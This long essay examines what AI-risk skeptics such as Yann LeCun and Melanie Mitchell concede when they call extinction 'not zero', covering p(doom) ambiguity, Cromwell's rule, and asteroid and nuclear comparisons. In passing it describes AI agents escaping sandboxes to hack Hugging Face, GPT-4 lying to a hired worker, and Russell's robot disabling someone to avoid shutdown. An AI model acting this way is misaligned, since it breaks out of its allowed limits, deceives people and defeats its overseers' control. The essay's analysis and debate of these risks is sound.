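# When Skeptics Grant a Small but Nonzero Chance of AI Catastrophe

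## What "possible but negligible" says, and what it leaves out

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes the death of every human being. Proponents are researchers who think the chance is high enough to act on, while skeptics think it is negligible or not worth acting on. Yet several well-known skeptics have said, or have been quoted as saying, that they can't rule it out, including the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and Andrew Ng, and the cognitive scientists Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker. A concession here means a statement that AI catastrophe is possible but very unlikely. Proponents like to collect concessions because even a small chance of everyone dying sounds like a lot. Skeptics mostly don't think they have given anything away. Who is right depends on exactly what the skeptic granted, which is hard to tell from the usual wording.

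In August 2026, Fortune asked Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, for her odds on AI wiping out the human race. She answered "not zero" and added, "Anything beyond that is just me guessing" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Ibrahim is not a skeptic. She signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023, and which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date, so people who put the chance anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two could sign it.

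A month after Ibrahim's interview, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* opened by reporting that researchers had shaken the world by acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. One researcher in that September's public alarm, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, had put the chance at more than 10%, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. "Non-zero" can describe both that estimate and one in a billion. Skeptics use the same words to reassure people that, although nobody can call catastrophe impossible, it's so unlikely that they can get on with their lives.

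### Why "not zero" commits a speaker to so little

No AI has ever wiped out a species, so nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by counting past cases. Any such probability has to be a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising that number when new evidence comes in.

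Cromwell's rule is never to assign a starting probability of zero to anything logically possible, or of one to anything that could logically be false. The statistician Dennis Lindley took the name from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

A blog post, *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (2008), illustrates the reason with a drunk who claims to predict coin tosses and gets ten out of ten right. Put some numbers on it. Say you start by giving the drunk one chance in a million of having the gift. If the gift is real, every call will be right. If it isn't, each call has a one-in-two chance of being right anyway. So every correct call doubles the odds in the drunk's favor, and after *n* correct calls a starting probability *p* has become

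p / (p + (1 − p) / 2ⁿ)

With *p* at one in a million, ten correct calls bring you to about one in a thousand, twenty to 51%, and thirty to 99.9%. If you start from exactly zero, the top of the fraction stays zero, and your probability won't rise however many tosses the drunk calls correctly. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point in terms of log odds, where zero probability is infinitely far from any ordinary starting point and only infinitely strong evidence could take you there.

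Nobody sensible, then, assigns a probability of zero to a matter of fact. Lindley wanted to keep a little probability, such as one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples of it wouldn't change your mind. Skeptics therefore concede little by granting that the chance of AI extinction is "not zero", since the same is true of the green cheese. The software engineer Grady Booch has compared his own figure to the chance that all the oxygen in his room drifts into one corner and suffocates him, which is physically possible.

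A few people break the rule, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has put his figure at 0%. If a proponent persuaded him to say "nonzero", that would be progress, because he would then have to say what evidence could change his mind. But he would have conceded only a point about how to reason, and nothing yet about how dangerous AI is.

### What a usable estimate has to specify

Suppose a skeptic does give a number. A number for what?

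The first thing to specify is the outcome. Extinction means that every human being dies. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control, for instance a world in which AI systems run everything and people live on without a say. A catastrophe is a disaster short of extinction. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, specifies that he means only extinction by AI. Many people don't specify which outcome they mean. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes the phrase in his title from other people's usage and reasonably asks which outcomes count as similarly bad. The short post *Taboo P(doom)* objects that "doom" covers both the death of everyone and a future in which everyone born lives very well but humanity misses out on nearly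 all the value it could have had.

The phrase also leaves out the time span. Hubinger's figure was for the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, has put the chance at 10% to 20% within three decades. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers to stop worrying, but the scenario in his headline had a deadline of 2030, so someone could agree with the headline and still be quite frightened about later decades.

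An estimate can also be conditional. Some people estimate the chance of catastrophe assuming that somebody builds AI far more capable than humans. Others include their doubts about whether anyone will, which lowers their estimate even if they are no more confident that such AI would be safe.

The condition people most often forget is that precautions will be taken. In September 2026, the founder of 15.ai, a software engineer who goes by "15", put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1%, reasoning that humanity will always find ways to intervene. That may well be right, but it would be odd to use the figure as an argument against intervening, since it is low only because people are expected to intervene.

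The effects of these choices multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% if superhuman AI arrives and nobody takes precautions. She expects precautions that would cut this to 1%. She also thinks that an existential catastrophe would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, that superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and that any catastrophe would follow its arrival almost immediately.

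| What someone asks her | Arithmetic | Her honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, if superhuman AI arrives and nobody takes precautions? | starting belief | 5% |
| The same, with the precautions she expects? | 5% × 1/5 | 1% |
| Extinction, with those precautions, if superhuman AI arrives? | 1% × 1/10 | 0.1% |
| Extinction within ten years, all things considered? | 0.1% × 1/10 | 0.01% |

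The same person could truthfully give one journalist an estimate of one in ten thousand and another an estimate of one in twenty, so the first might report her as a skeptic and the second as a worrier.

In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano publicly gave different probabilities for different outcomes: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. In the discussion afterwards he put takeover at perhaps 50% if nobody made any policy effort to avoid it, but warned that "no effort" is hard to pin down.

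The usual label, p(doom), leaves out all of this. It is shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined it in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, where he wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently and suspected that they wanted attention. Newspapers began using the term in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

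King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people worried about AI to drop the term, partly because it can refer to death within ten years or within two hundred, and may or may not assume that someone builds superintelligence. A reader's comment below the essay shows how two people can misunderstand each other when they use the term differently. Alice says 90%, meaning the chance that humanity loses control, while Bob says 5%, meaning the chance that everyone dies. Bob also thinks loss of control is about 95% likely, but considers building AI worth it. Alice leaves believing that Bob expects things to turn out fine, and they never discuss their serious disagreement over whether building AI is worth losing control.

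### Alexander's attempt to dissolve the dispute

Perhaps none of this matters if both sides want the same thing done. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a response to articles claiming that outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared AI while the people who built it, usually represented by Ng and LeCun, did not. He listed eminent researchers who had publicly expressed some version of the worry, from Alan Turing to Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook.

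Alexander then said that he didn't really believe in the controversy. Skeptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and he and the leading worriers agreed with both points. The worriers didn't expect AI sooner, either. Researchers in a 2014 survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040 on average, and two prominent worriers, Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, expected it later than that. As Alexander told it, skeptics and believers both thought that a couple of bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic, and they differed in which point they emphasized.

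His strongest evidence was the skeptics' own words. LeCun had called an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but he also wrote that "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines", much as bioethics panels had prepared for genetic engineering. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the subject of headlines saying that AI would not kill us, had told NPR that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was "low, small". Horvitz later signed the 2023 statement. Proponents were pleased with the post. Within days, Krakovna (2015) recommended it in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks.

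Alexander's list shows that some respectable people were worried, but it can't show how common they were, because he included only people who had made strong statements on the subject. The agreement on action was real, but it covered only a few researchers, some panels, and some guidelines. Every measure has an action threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which it is worth its cost. For measures this cheap the threshold is tiny, so two people's estimates can both exceed it even if they differ a thousandfold. Alexander saw serious differences over how quickly to act, which he traced to disagreement about whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to deal with the problem when it came. One of his first commenters, who was willing to be called an "AI risk fanatic", already wanted more than a few smart people working on the problem.

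### Estimates, admissions and refusals

Once the proposals cost more than a few salaries, it matters what kind of remark a skeptic has made. Some remarks are estimates, which can be percentages or comparisons such as "less likely than an asteroid strike". Because an estimate indicates how likely catastrophe is, other people can dispute it or weigh it against the cost of a measure.

In other remarks, skeptics admit only that they can't disprove catastrophe. "I can't prove it won't happen" follows Cromwell's rule, and anyone should say it about any logically possible future event. It doesn't reveal how likely the speaker thinks the event is. If a proponent responds by multiplying a 1% chance by eight billion lives, the 1% came from the proponent.

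Some people refuse to give an estimate. Ibrahim gave none beyond "not zero". Her chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained his refusal in July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Fridman had asked for the probability that human civilization destroys itself, without specifying a date or mentioning AI. Hassabis answered that a number would imply a precision nobody has, but that the chance was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Only "non-negligible" is informative, and a skeptic would deny it. Hassabis also thought that research on the risks probably needed ten times more effort.

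Refusing to estimate the probability of catastrophe is different from giving a low estimate. Gowers, a mathematician, joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Someone else could be just as unsure and dismiss the issue.

Some people also give an estimate but, in the same answer, call every guess wild, which amounts to refusing to estimate. Hinton gives his 10% to 20% and then says that anybody who estimates such things is "really just making a wild guess". Axios reports that LeCun also thinks any guess is a wild one, but he still makes a loose estimate by calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

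## Yann LeCun: a risk ranked below nuclear war

Yann LeCun is usually at the bottom of lists of p(doom) estimates. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI. Journalists call the three the godfathers of AI. Hinton and Bengio have since become frightened of what they helped to build, but LeCun hasn't. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs, which is working on a different kind of AI.

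In 2015 LeCun was calling an AI uprising very unlikely while asking for precautionary measures. By 2023 he was a good deal ruder.

### What LeCun said, and when

On June 13, 2023, two weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk* came out, LeCun told journalists at a Meta press event in Paris that the idea of AI gravely threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world as "a projection of human nature on machines." He agreed that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this would take many years, and he trusted experts to keep the machines safe.

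Later accounts credit the phrase to different outlets. TechSpot credited the BBC with the remarks, while *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (AI Now Institute, 2023) credited MIT Technology Review. Most likely several outlets had reporters in the same room. Kahn (2023), who was certainly there, applied "preposterous" to the people who worry about existential risk in the article *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*.

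In October 2024 LeCun told the Wall Street Journal, "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S." According to TechSpot, he was answering a question about whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. PC Gamer described the question as whether AI would grow so powerful that it could threaten us. Neither version mentions extinction, a date or a probability, though someone who thinks AI can't even threaten humanity presumably thinks it can't kill everyone.

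So far LeCun has conceded nothing. His remark that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which Axios printed in September 2026, looks most like a concession. Axios didn't report where or when he said it, or what question he was answering, and the original source remains untraced. The remark might be years older than the article.

His remarks dated 2026 are mostly about the harm the warnings do. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026), he called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", and said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and then cause human extinction. LeCun offered no figures for this. He has a fair point that a false alarm does harm, but a true alarm would depress teenagers too, so the point doesn't help anyone decide whether this alarm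 is false.

The same goes for his remarks about motives. He told Axios that AI chiefs talk up their products' power because they have a "vested interest", and while still at Meta he wrote on Threads that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", as The Decoder reported. PC Gamer raised the question of motives on LeCun's side too, adding in its headline on the "B.S." remark that this was the attitude to expect from a company with so much at stake in AI.

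Forlini (2026) reported on October 1, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that LeCun wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but the headline's "zero concerns" were about a recent string of incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. People can be entirely unworried about something they think possible, as most of us are about lightning, so quoting the headline would misleadingly suggest that LeCun puts the chance of extinction at zero.

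Later that month LeCun came close to saying the risk was zero. At a roundtable in Seoul, he said that AI taking over the world was mere science fiction and that a superpowered AI couldn't suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on the Korean site iNews24. In a 2023 exchange on Twitter he had called such a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming ability almost at once, "utterly impossible". Taken literally, "utterly impossible" breaks Cromwell's rule. But he was describing only the sudden version of the danger, so it's unclear how likely he thinks the slow one is.

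### Where the figure of 0.01% comes from

The lists usually give LeCun a figure of under 0.01%, and they tend to add that this is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out.

The earliest dated article known to have both is TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from April 2024, which was mainly about a researcher who considers doom practically certain. TechRadar didn't quote LeCun, but it referred readers to a list of other people's estimates, probably PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Its list describes LeCun as "one of three godfathers of AI, works at Meta" and adds "less likely than an asteroid" in brackets, and TechRadar introduced him in almost the same words.

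No statement in LeCun's own words has turned up for either the percentage or the asteroid comparison. He may well have made one, since he argues on social media a great deal, but for now the figure is known only from what other people say he thinks. The attribution has also become firmer as people repeat it. In January 2026, the JLW Newsletter (2026) printed the asteroid comparison in quotation marks, as if LeCun had said it.

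Even if the figure is genuine, it isn't a usable estimate, because nobody who repeats it specifies whether it covers only extinction or any existential catastrophe, or by what date.

### Why he thinks the chance is low

LeCun's reasons are much better documented than his number, and they begin with what current AI can't do. In January 2026 he argued at Davos that large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT, had succeeded "because language is easy". He said they could pass the bar exam and write code but "don't really deal with the real world", and that this is why nobody has a domestic robot (Fortune, 2026). In an April lecture at Brown University, he said that "AI sucks" and that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In May he told Axios that AI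 tools were "still not very good at reasoning" and wouldn't reach human level "for quite a while".

By October, in Seoul, LeCun was making an exception for mathematics and software, saying that in other fields current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated. The exception is large because AI is itself software. A system that is good at writing software can help build its successor even if it never learns physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

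This reason is about timing, since LeCun expects machines to outsmart people eventually. He founded AMI Labs to develop what language models lack, and if it succeeds, this reason will no longer be reassuring.

LeCun also stays calm because he doesn't think intelligence creates a drive to dominate. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his 2019 Scientific American article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people confuse the two. Humans have the drive because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank. Machines have no such history, and intelligence alone won't make them want to rule. LeCun has since pointed out that the smartest people don't always end up in charge.

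Stuart Russell, the textbook author, objected in an online debate about the article that a machine could turn on people without any wish to rule. He gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone might switch it off on the way, the robot will disable that person if it can, because doing so makes the coffee more likely to arrive. LeCun replied that only a very stupid engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. If the machine misbehaved in an unforeseen way, engineers could add another safeguard, much as societies use laws and schooling to correct people. This reply made his case depend less on the psychology of machines and more on the competence of their builders.

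He does have a design in mind, which he calls objective-driven AI. The machine would contain a model of the world that predicts what each possible action would lead to. Before acting, it would score every predicted outcome in two ways: by how far it falls short of the task, and by how badly it violates guardrails that engineers have built in. Then it would choose the action *a* with the lowest total cost,

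T(f(s, a)) + G(f(s, a))

where *s* is the present situation, *f* is the world model's prediction, *T* is the cost of falling short of the task, and *G* is the cost of violating the guardrails. In Russell's example, disabling a person would make *G* so large that no coffee could compensate for it. A language model has no such step. It produces its answer a piece at a time, and its makers can only train it away from bad answers, though LeCun said in Seoul that this kind of training could stop it from giving dangerous ones.

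### Marcus's charge of circularity

LeCun argued in a long post, which Steven Pinker later endorsed, that people would go on setting the agenda because they would design AI to resemble a brilliant member of staff with no desire to dominate. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Marcus agreed that everyone wants to build such AI but accused LeCun of assuming that engineers can. In his view, the post didn't show that they can and instead used its conclusion, that humans will stay in control, as a premise. He also noted that LeCun's employer couldn't yet stop its language models from making things up, which he didn't find reassuring.

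The objective-driven design narrows the problem but does not remove it. Engineers have to define *G* so that it covers every serious harm, and *f* has to predict those harms correctly. A machine that searches hard for the lowest total will tend to find whatever the engineers forgot to penalize.

LeCun's best answer is that nobody has to work out in advance how to make AI safe. He said in Paris that asking today how to make human-level AI safe is like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later built turbojets and made them extremely reliable. He expects AI to improve gradually, field by field, so its builders should see each kind of failure in a weak system before a strong one. In his view, people will still be able to switch the machine off at its data center, and if a design turns out to be dangerous, "you just don't build it".

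This avoids the circularity because LeCun no longer assumes that humans will stay in control. He predicts instead that failures will appear early, while they are still small, and that companies will respond to them, and events can count for or against that prediction.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed their sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments that should have contained them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed", and said such incidents were "totally preventable". He may be right, and what happened can be explained without a drive to dominate. But the defense is awkward for him because his low estimate of the risk depends on competent engineering, and one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to prevent the incident.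 LeCun could fairly reply that he predicted early failures that everyone would survive. Still, his turbojet analogy is least helpful for what most worries proponents of the risk argument, which is that an AI, unlike a badly designed engine, might look for a way around the people testing it.

His estimate also depends on people taking precautions, as the founder of 15.ai expects them to, and in particular on their not building what turns out to be unsafe. Yet LeCun told the Paris journalists that keeping research "under lock and key" would be a mistake, and in Seoul he opposed calls to slow development. That leaves companies that are racing one another to decide what not to build.

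### How high a ceiling is nuclear war?

If LeCun did say that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust, he set a fairly loose upper limit on his estimate. If he thinks full-scale nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century, "a lot less likely" could mean 1%, which is a hundred times the figure on the lists. If he puts nuclear war at 1%, it could mean 0.01%. He is not on record with an estimate for nuclear war, so readers can't work out his estimate of doom from the comparison.

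The outcomes may differ as well. Marcus thinks that a nuclear war would kill an enormous number of people but doubts that it would kill everyone. If LeCun was comparing human extinction with a war that most of humanity might survive, many people who worry about AI could agree with him.

Governments consider nuclear war likely enough to work to prevent. The United States alone budgets more than $2 billion a year to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, and there are also treaties, inspectors and hotlines to keep a war from starting. A danger could rank well below nuclear war and still deserve a lot of attention. LeCun's defenders can answer that thousands of nuclear warheads exist and that a state has already used two on cities, while nobody has built an AI that could kill everyone. That's a good reason to rank nuclear war first, but it doesn't settle how low a danger must rank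 before people can ignore it.

### The asteroid comparison

An asteroid is a much more demanding comparison, because astronomers have actual figures for the risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that an asteroid more than ten kilometers across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits the Earth in roughly one century out of 1.5 million. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids of that size that come near Earth, and none is on course to hit it, so Ord put the chance for the next hundred years at less than one in 150 million. After adding comets and smaller asteroids, which might ruin civilization without killing everybody, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in a million.

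The two halves of LeCun's supposed estimate differ by a factor of a hundred. Someone who thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out should put the risk under 0.0001%, but the lists put his estimate at under 0.01%. Both can be true, since a risk below one in a million is also below one in ten thousand, but people who quote them together as one opinion probably haven't checked the asteroid risk.

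Governments spend money even on the risk of an asteroid impact. In the mid-2020s NASA has been budgeting about $250 million a year for planetary defense, most of it for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. In 2022 it spent more than $300 million on a mission that deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. A proponent can therefore tell LeCun that even if he is right about the odds, governments already pay to guard against disasters that are about as unlikely.

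The argument is weaker than it sounds, because most of that money isn't for preventing extinction. NEO Surveyor mainly looks for asteroids from about 140 meters across, which could destroy a city or a region and hit far more often than the largest ones. NASA set out in 1998 to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across, and that search was cheap. *Defending Planet Earth*, a 2010 National Research Council report, put American spending on asteroid searches at about $4 million a year.

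That search also gives the skeptic the best reply. Scientists can measure the asteroid risk by counting craters and tracking orbits, whereas any figure for AI is somebody's opinion. The search costs little and doesn't interrupt other useful work, but slowing AI down would hold back a technology that LeCun expects to make everybody more efficient. On this view, the asteroid precedent supports monitoring AI, such as by testing what new systems can do, but doesn't support a pause. LeCun seems open to such monitoring, since he said in Seoul that AI development would be safer than building jets given proper safety standards. Whether small odds could justify stronger measures depends on a cost-benefit calculation.

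However, the estimated asteroid risk is so low partly because astronomers searched for asteroids, which is a problem for the skeptic. By Ord's figures, an asteroid between one and ten kilometers across hits in about one century in 6,000. After astronomers had found most of these asteroids and calculated their paths, the estimated chance for the coming century fell to one in 120,000. Nobody could have justified the lower figure before that search, and nobody has yet done a comparable search for AI.

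People who worry about AI risk also compare it with the risk from asteroids. Ord gave AI a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the century. That makes it a hundred thousand times as dangerous as asteroids and comets, which reverses the ranking that the lists attribute to LeCun. The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked readers of Time in 2023 to imagine that astronomers had spotted a large asteroid heading for Earth and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He thought humanity would take such a threat seriously. A skeptic could object that the astronomers in this comparison have already observed the asteroid, while an AI that could cause extinction is still hypothetical.

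Proponents disagree on whether LeCun has conceded anything. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a sympathetic post, called him the only one of the three godfathers "to not acknowledge the risks of advanced AI". PauseAI instead lists him with a very low p(doom), between a panel of forecasters and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Below the list, it tells readers that however high their own figure is, they probably agree that "we should not allow AI companies to gamble with our future". LeCun wouldn't agree, because he doesn't think the companies are gambling.

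## Melanie Mitchell and the Munk Debate of June 2023

Nine days after ridiculing the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity, LeCun argued against it on a stage in Toronto. His ally there, Melanie Mitchell, had reached the same conclusion for quite different reasons. Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, an American center for research on complex systems, and the author of the popular book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

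The Munk Debate of June 22, 2023, was part of a Canadian series in which the audience votes on a resolution before and after hearing the arguments. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes Roy Thomson Hall as sold out. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner, argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. In the first vote, 67% of the audience favored the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds.

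Mitchell had already debated Stuart Russell on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) reported that he argued the quest for true AI was one of the great existential risks of our time. Mind Matters' *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims* (2022) reported Mitchell's remark that people worried about science-fiction risks and people worried about everyday ones hardly talk to each other.

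### What Mitchell granted

In an interview before the debate, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, told Mitchell that "existential" covered a permanent setback to civilization as well as its end. She replied that if asked what AI would be like in 500 years, "there's no way I could possibly answer". But she said that today's systems had no agency or desires, and that the scenario of AI killing off all of humanity was so extreme that people should be very careful about putting it forward.

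That is a refusal to forecast the distant future rather than a concession.

Griffiths also asked Mitchell which of the other side's arguments she found most credible. She chose the one about malicious people using AI, and called it "the only plausible one". She then asked whether AI would give such people some new and incredibly powerful way to destroy humanity, and answered, "I don't believe it." Quoting only the first remark would make her seem to concede more than she did. She accepted that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but she didn't consider any of this an existential threat, because she thought society's many layers of institutions and technology protect it from sudden shocks.

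She probably went further on stage. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, describes a speaker conceding that nobody can call the risk zero, while judging it quite low and hard to quantify. The summary doesn't name the speaker, but it was most likely Mitchell, because the same passage includes her argument that existential risk takes attention away from disinformation and bias.

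Mitchell never gave a probability of AI catastrophe, and Karl von Wendt (2023) noted in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that she refused to. Von Wendt, who wants the public to worry more about AI, thought it obvious that her number would have been below one in a hundred million, but that is his guess.

Mitchell didn't give a date either. The resolution had no time limit, but her denials covered the "near" or "foreseeable" future, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) complained in *Munk AI debate* that she didn't specify how many years that was. Most of the period that worries Bengio and Tegmark lies between the next few years, about which she was confident, and the year 2523, about which she wouldn't say anything.

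Mitchell was also confident partly because, like LeCun, she expected people to take precautions that would keep the risk low. Griffiths suggested that regulation had so far kept genetic engineering from becoming the threat people once feared, and Mitchell agreed: "I think we will do the same with AI."

Since then she has mostly discussed what AI systems understand and how anyone could tell. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the transcript of a public event at Princeton, Narayanan and Mitchell talk about a chatbot that couldn't draw a room without an elephant in it and then said the picture contained no elephant. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley (2026) reports that Mitchell now has mixed feelings about a test of AI that she used to like. Her author page at The Yale Review, *Melanie Mitchell*, lists a June 2026 essay, "Jagged Intelligence", subtitled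 "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs". Two months later, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she explained why AI doesn't think or reason as humans do. So she does consider language models dangerous in some way, but she is not on record with a probability of extinction, in 2023 or since.

### Her case that the threat is speculation

In her opening statement, Mitchell went through the ways AI might kill everyone. One was a malevolent superintelligence, a machine far smarter than people that turns against them. She saw no scientific evidence that anyone was on course to build one. Researchers had made similar predictions in the 1950s and 60s and been wrong. She accepted that the brain is a kind of machine, so human-level AI is possible in principle. But human intelligence is adapted to human needs and social life, and she thought a system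 that only learns from human data misses much of what people know about the world.

Another scenario was a machine that tries to help but misunderstands its instructions, for instance by removing humans to fix climate change. Mitchell considers this incoherent because a machine smarter than people in every respect would have the common sense to know what they were asking for and why. A machine without it, she argues, wouldn't be superintelligent, and nobody should give it unchecked power.

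Mitchell last considered a group of people who want to destroy humanity and use AI to do it. Terrorists could attempt a devastating attack without AI, she said, since information about making weapons is already online. They would need a long run of improbable successes to kill everybody.

Mitchell also thought that reporters were exaggerating what AI could do. A popular story at the time was that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker about why. She looked into it and told Griffiths that GPT-4 couldn't access the web, and that a human had suggested hiring someone and had typed everything in. Her correction was good, but it is now out of date, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need a human to type in each step.

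Byrnes supports the resolution, but he shares Mitchell's doubts about language models and thinks they are probably a dead end. He objects to her certainty. Other researchers are working on causal reasoning, on intuitive physics, on robots that learn from the world, and on ideas nobody else has heard of. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was an obscure part of the field. He doesn't think anyone should be 99% sure that AI will take more than thirty years to gain some ability, or that it will take less. People often plan thirty years ahead, when they build infrastructure or save for retirement, so it's odd to call such a period unforeseeable.

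He also thinks Mitchell's point about common sense conflates knowing a rule with caring about it. It's common sense that mice are smaller than elephants and that you shouldn't murder your friend and take his stuff. An intelligent sociopath knows both but doesn't care about the rule against murder. A machine might likewise understand exactly what people wanted and do something else. This answers the claim that a superintelligence would be safe because it understood us, but it doesn't show that an uncaring machine is likely.

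Their deepest disagreement is about evidence. Mitchell wanted assessments of the threat to rest on science and empirical data. Byrnes asks readers to imagine astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships approach the Earth, a little closer each year. Nobody would have a tested mathematical model of what the aliens would do, but "the probability is obviously negligible" would clearly be wrong. Mitchell could fairly reply that the astronomers can see the ships. Still, her standard is a better argument against confident predictions of doom than for confidence in safety, because no tested model supports that confidence either.

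### LeCun's promise not to build it

LeCun instead relied on people behaving sensibly. If nobody could make human-level AI safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". By Byrnes's account, he thought it might arrive within 5 to 20 years, possibly through his own research program, which Mitchell expected to fail. If he was right about the timing, her main reason for calm was wrong.

As a precedent, LeCun told Griffiths that in the 1950s people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and the American government funded Project Orion, a design for a nuclear-powered rocket. He said both were abandoned because they were too dangerous. It's a reasonable example, but drivers already had gasoline, so they lost little by giving up nuclear cars. In the same decade, governments built thousands of nuclear weapons, which they wanted because they were dangerous. LeCun made an exception for builders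 with bad intentions, but he expected good people to have the more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded.

In the interview, LeCun also called the language models of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe". He didn't believe that making them bigger would produce human-level intelligence, but said that if it did, the results would be intrinsically unsafe too, and people would eventually abandon them. He bet that the models would disappear within five years. That deadline is June 2028, and at the end of 2026 the leading companies are still building on them. He said of his own alternative, the objective-driven design, "we don't know if it works".

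This amounts to saying that AI would be dangerous if people built it badly, but that they won't build it that way. Bengio pointed out on stage that anyone who proposes solutions to a safety problem has acknowledged that the problem exists. Von Wendt came away with a better opinion of LeCun because LeCun had at least admitted that "there are certain things that must not be done".

Byrnes compares the disagreement to two views of fire risk. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an outside observer can say they aren't much of a problem. The fire chief thinks about them constantly, which is why they rarely spread. In this comparison, LeCun was talking like the observer, though he is one of the people who would have to prevent an AI catastrophe.

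How reassuring this is depends on how reliable the promise is. Break the risk into three factors:

risk = *u* × *b* × *k*

Here *u* is the chance that the first workable design for superhuman AI is unsafe, *b* is the chance that somebody builds it anyway, and *k* is the chance that it then kills everyone. According to von Wendt, LeCun compared the risk to that of being wiped out by an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in a hundred million. Suppose that *u* is one in ten and *k* is one in a hundred, which someone fairly relaxed about AI might accept. For the total risk to match the asteroid's, *b* has to be one in 100,000, which requires great confidence that every company and government on Earth will hold back.

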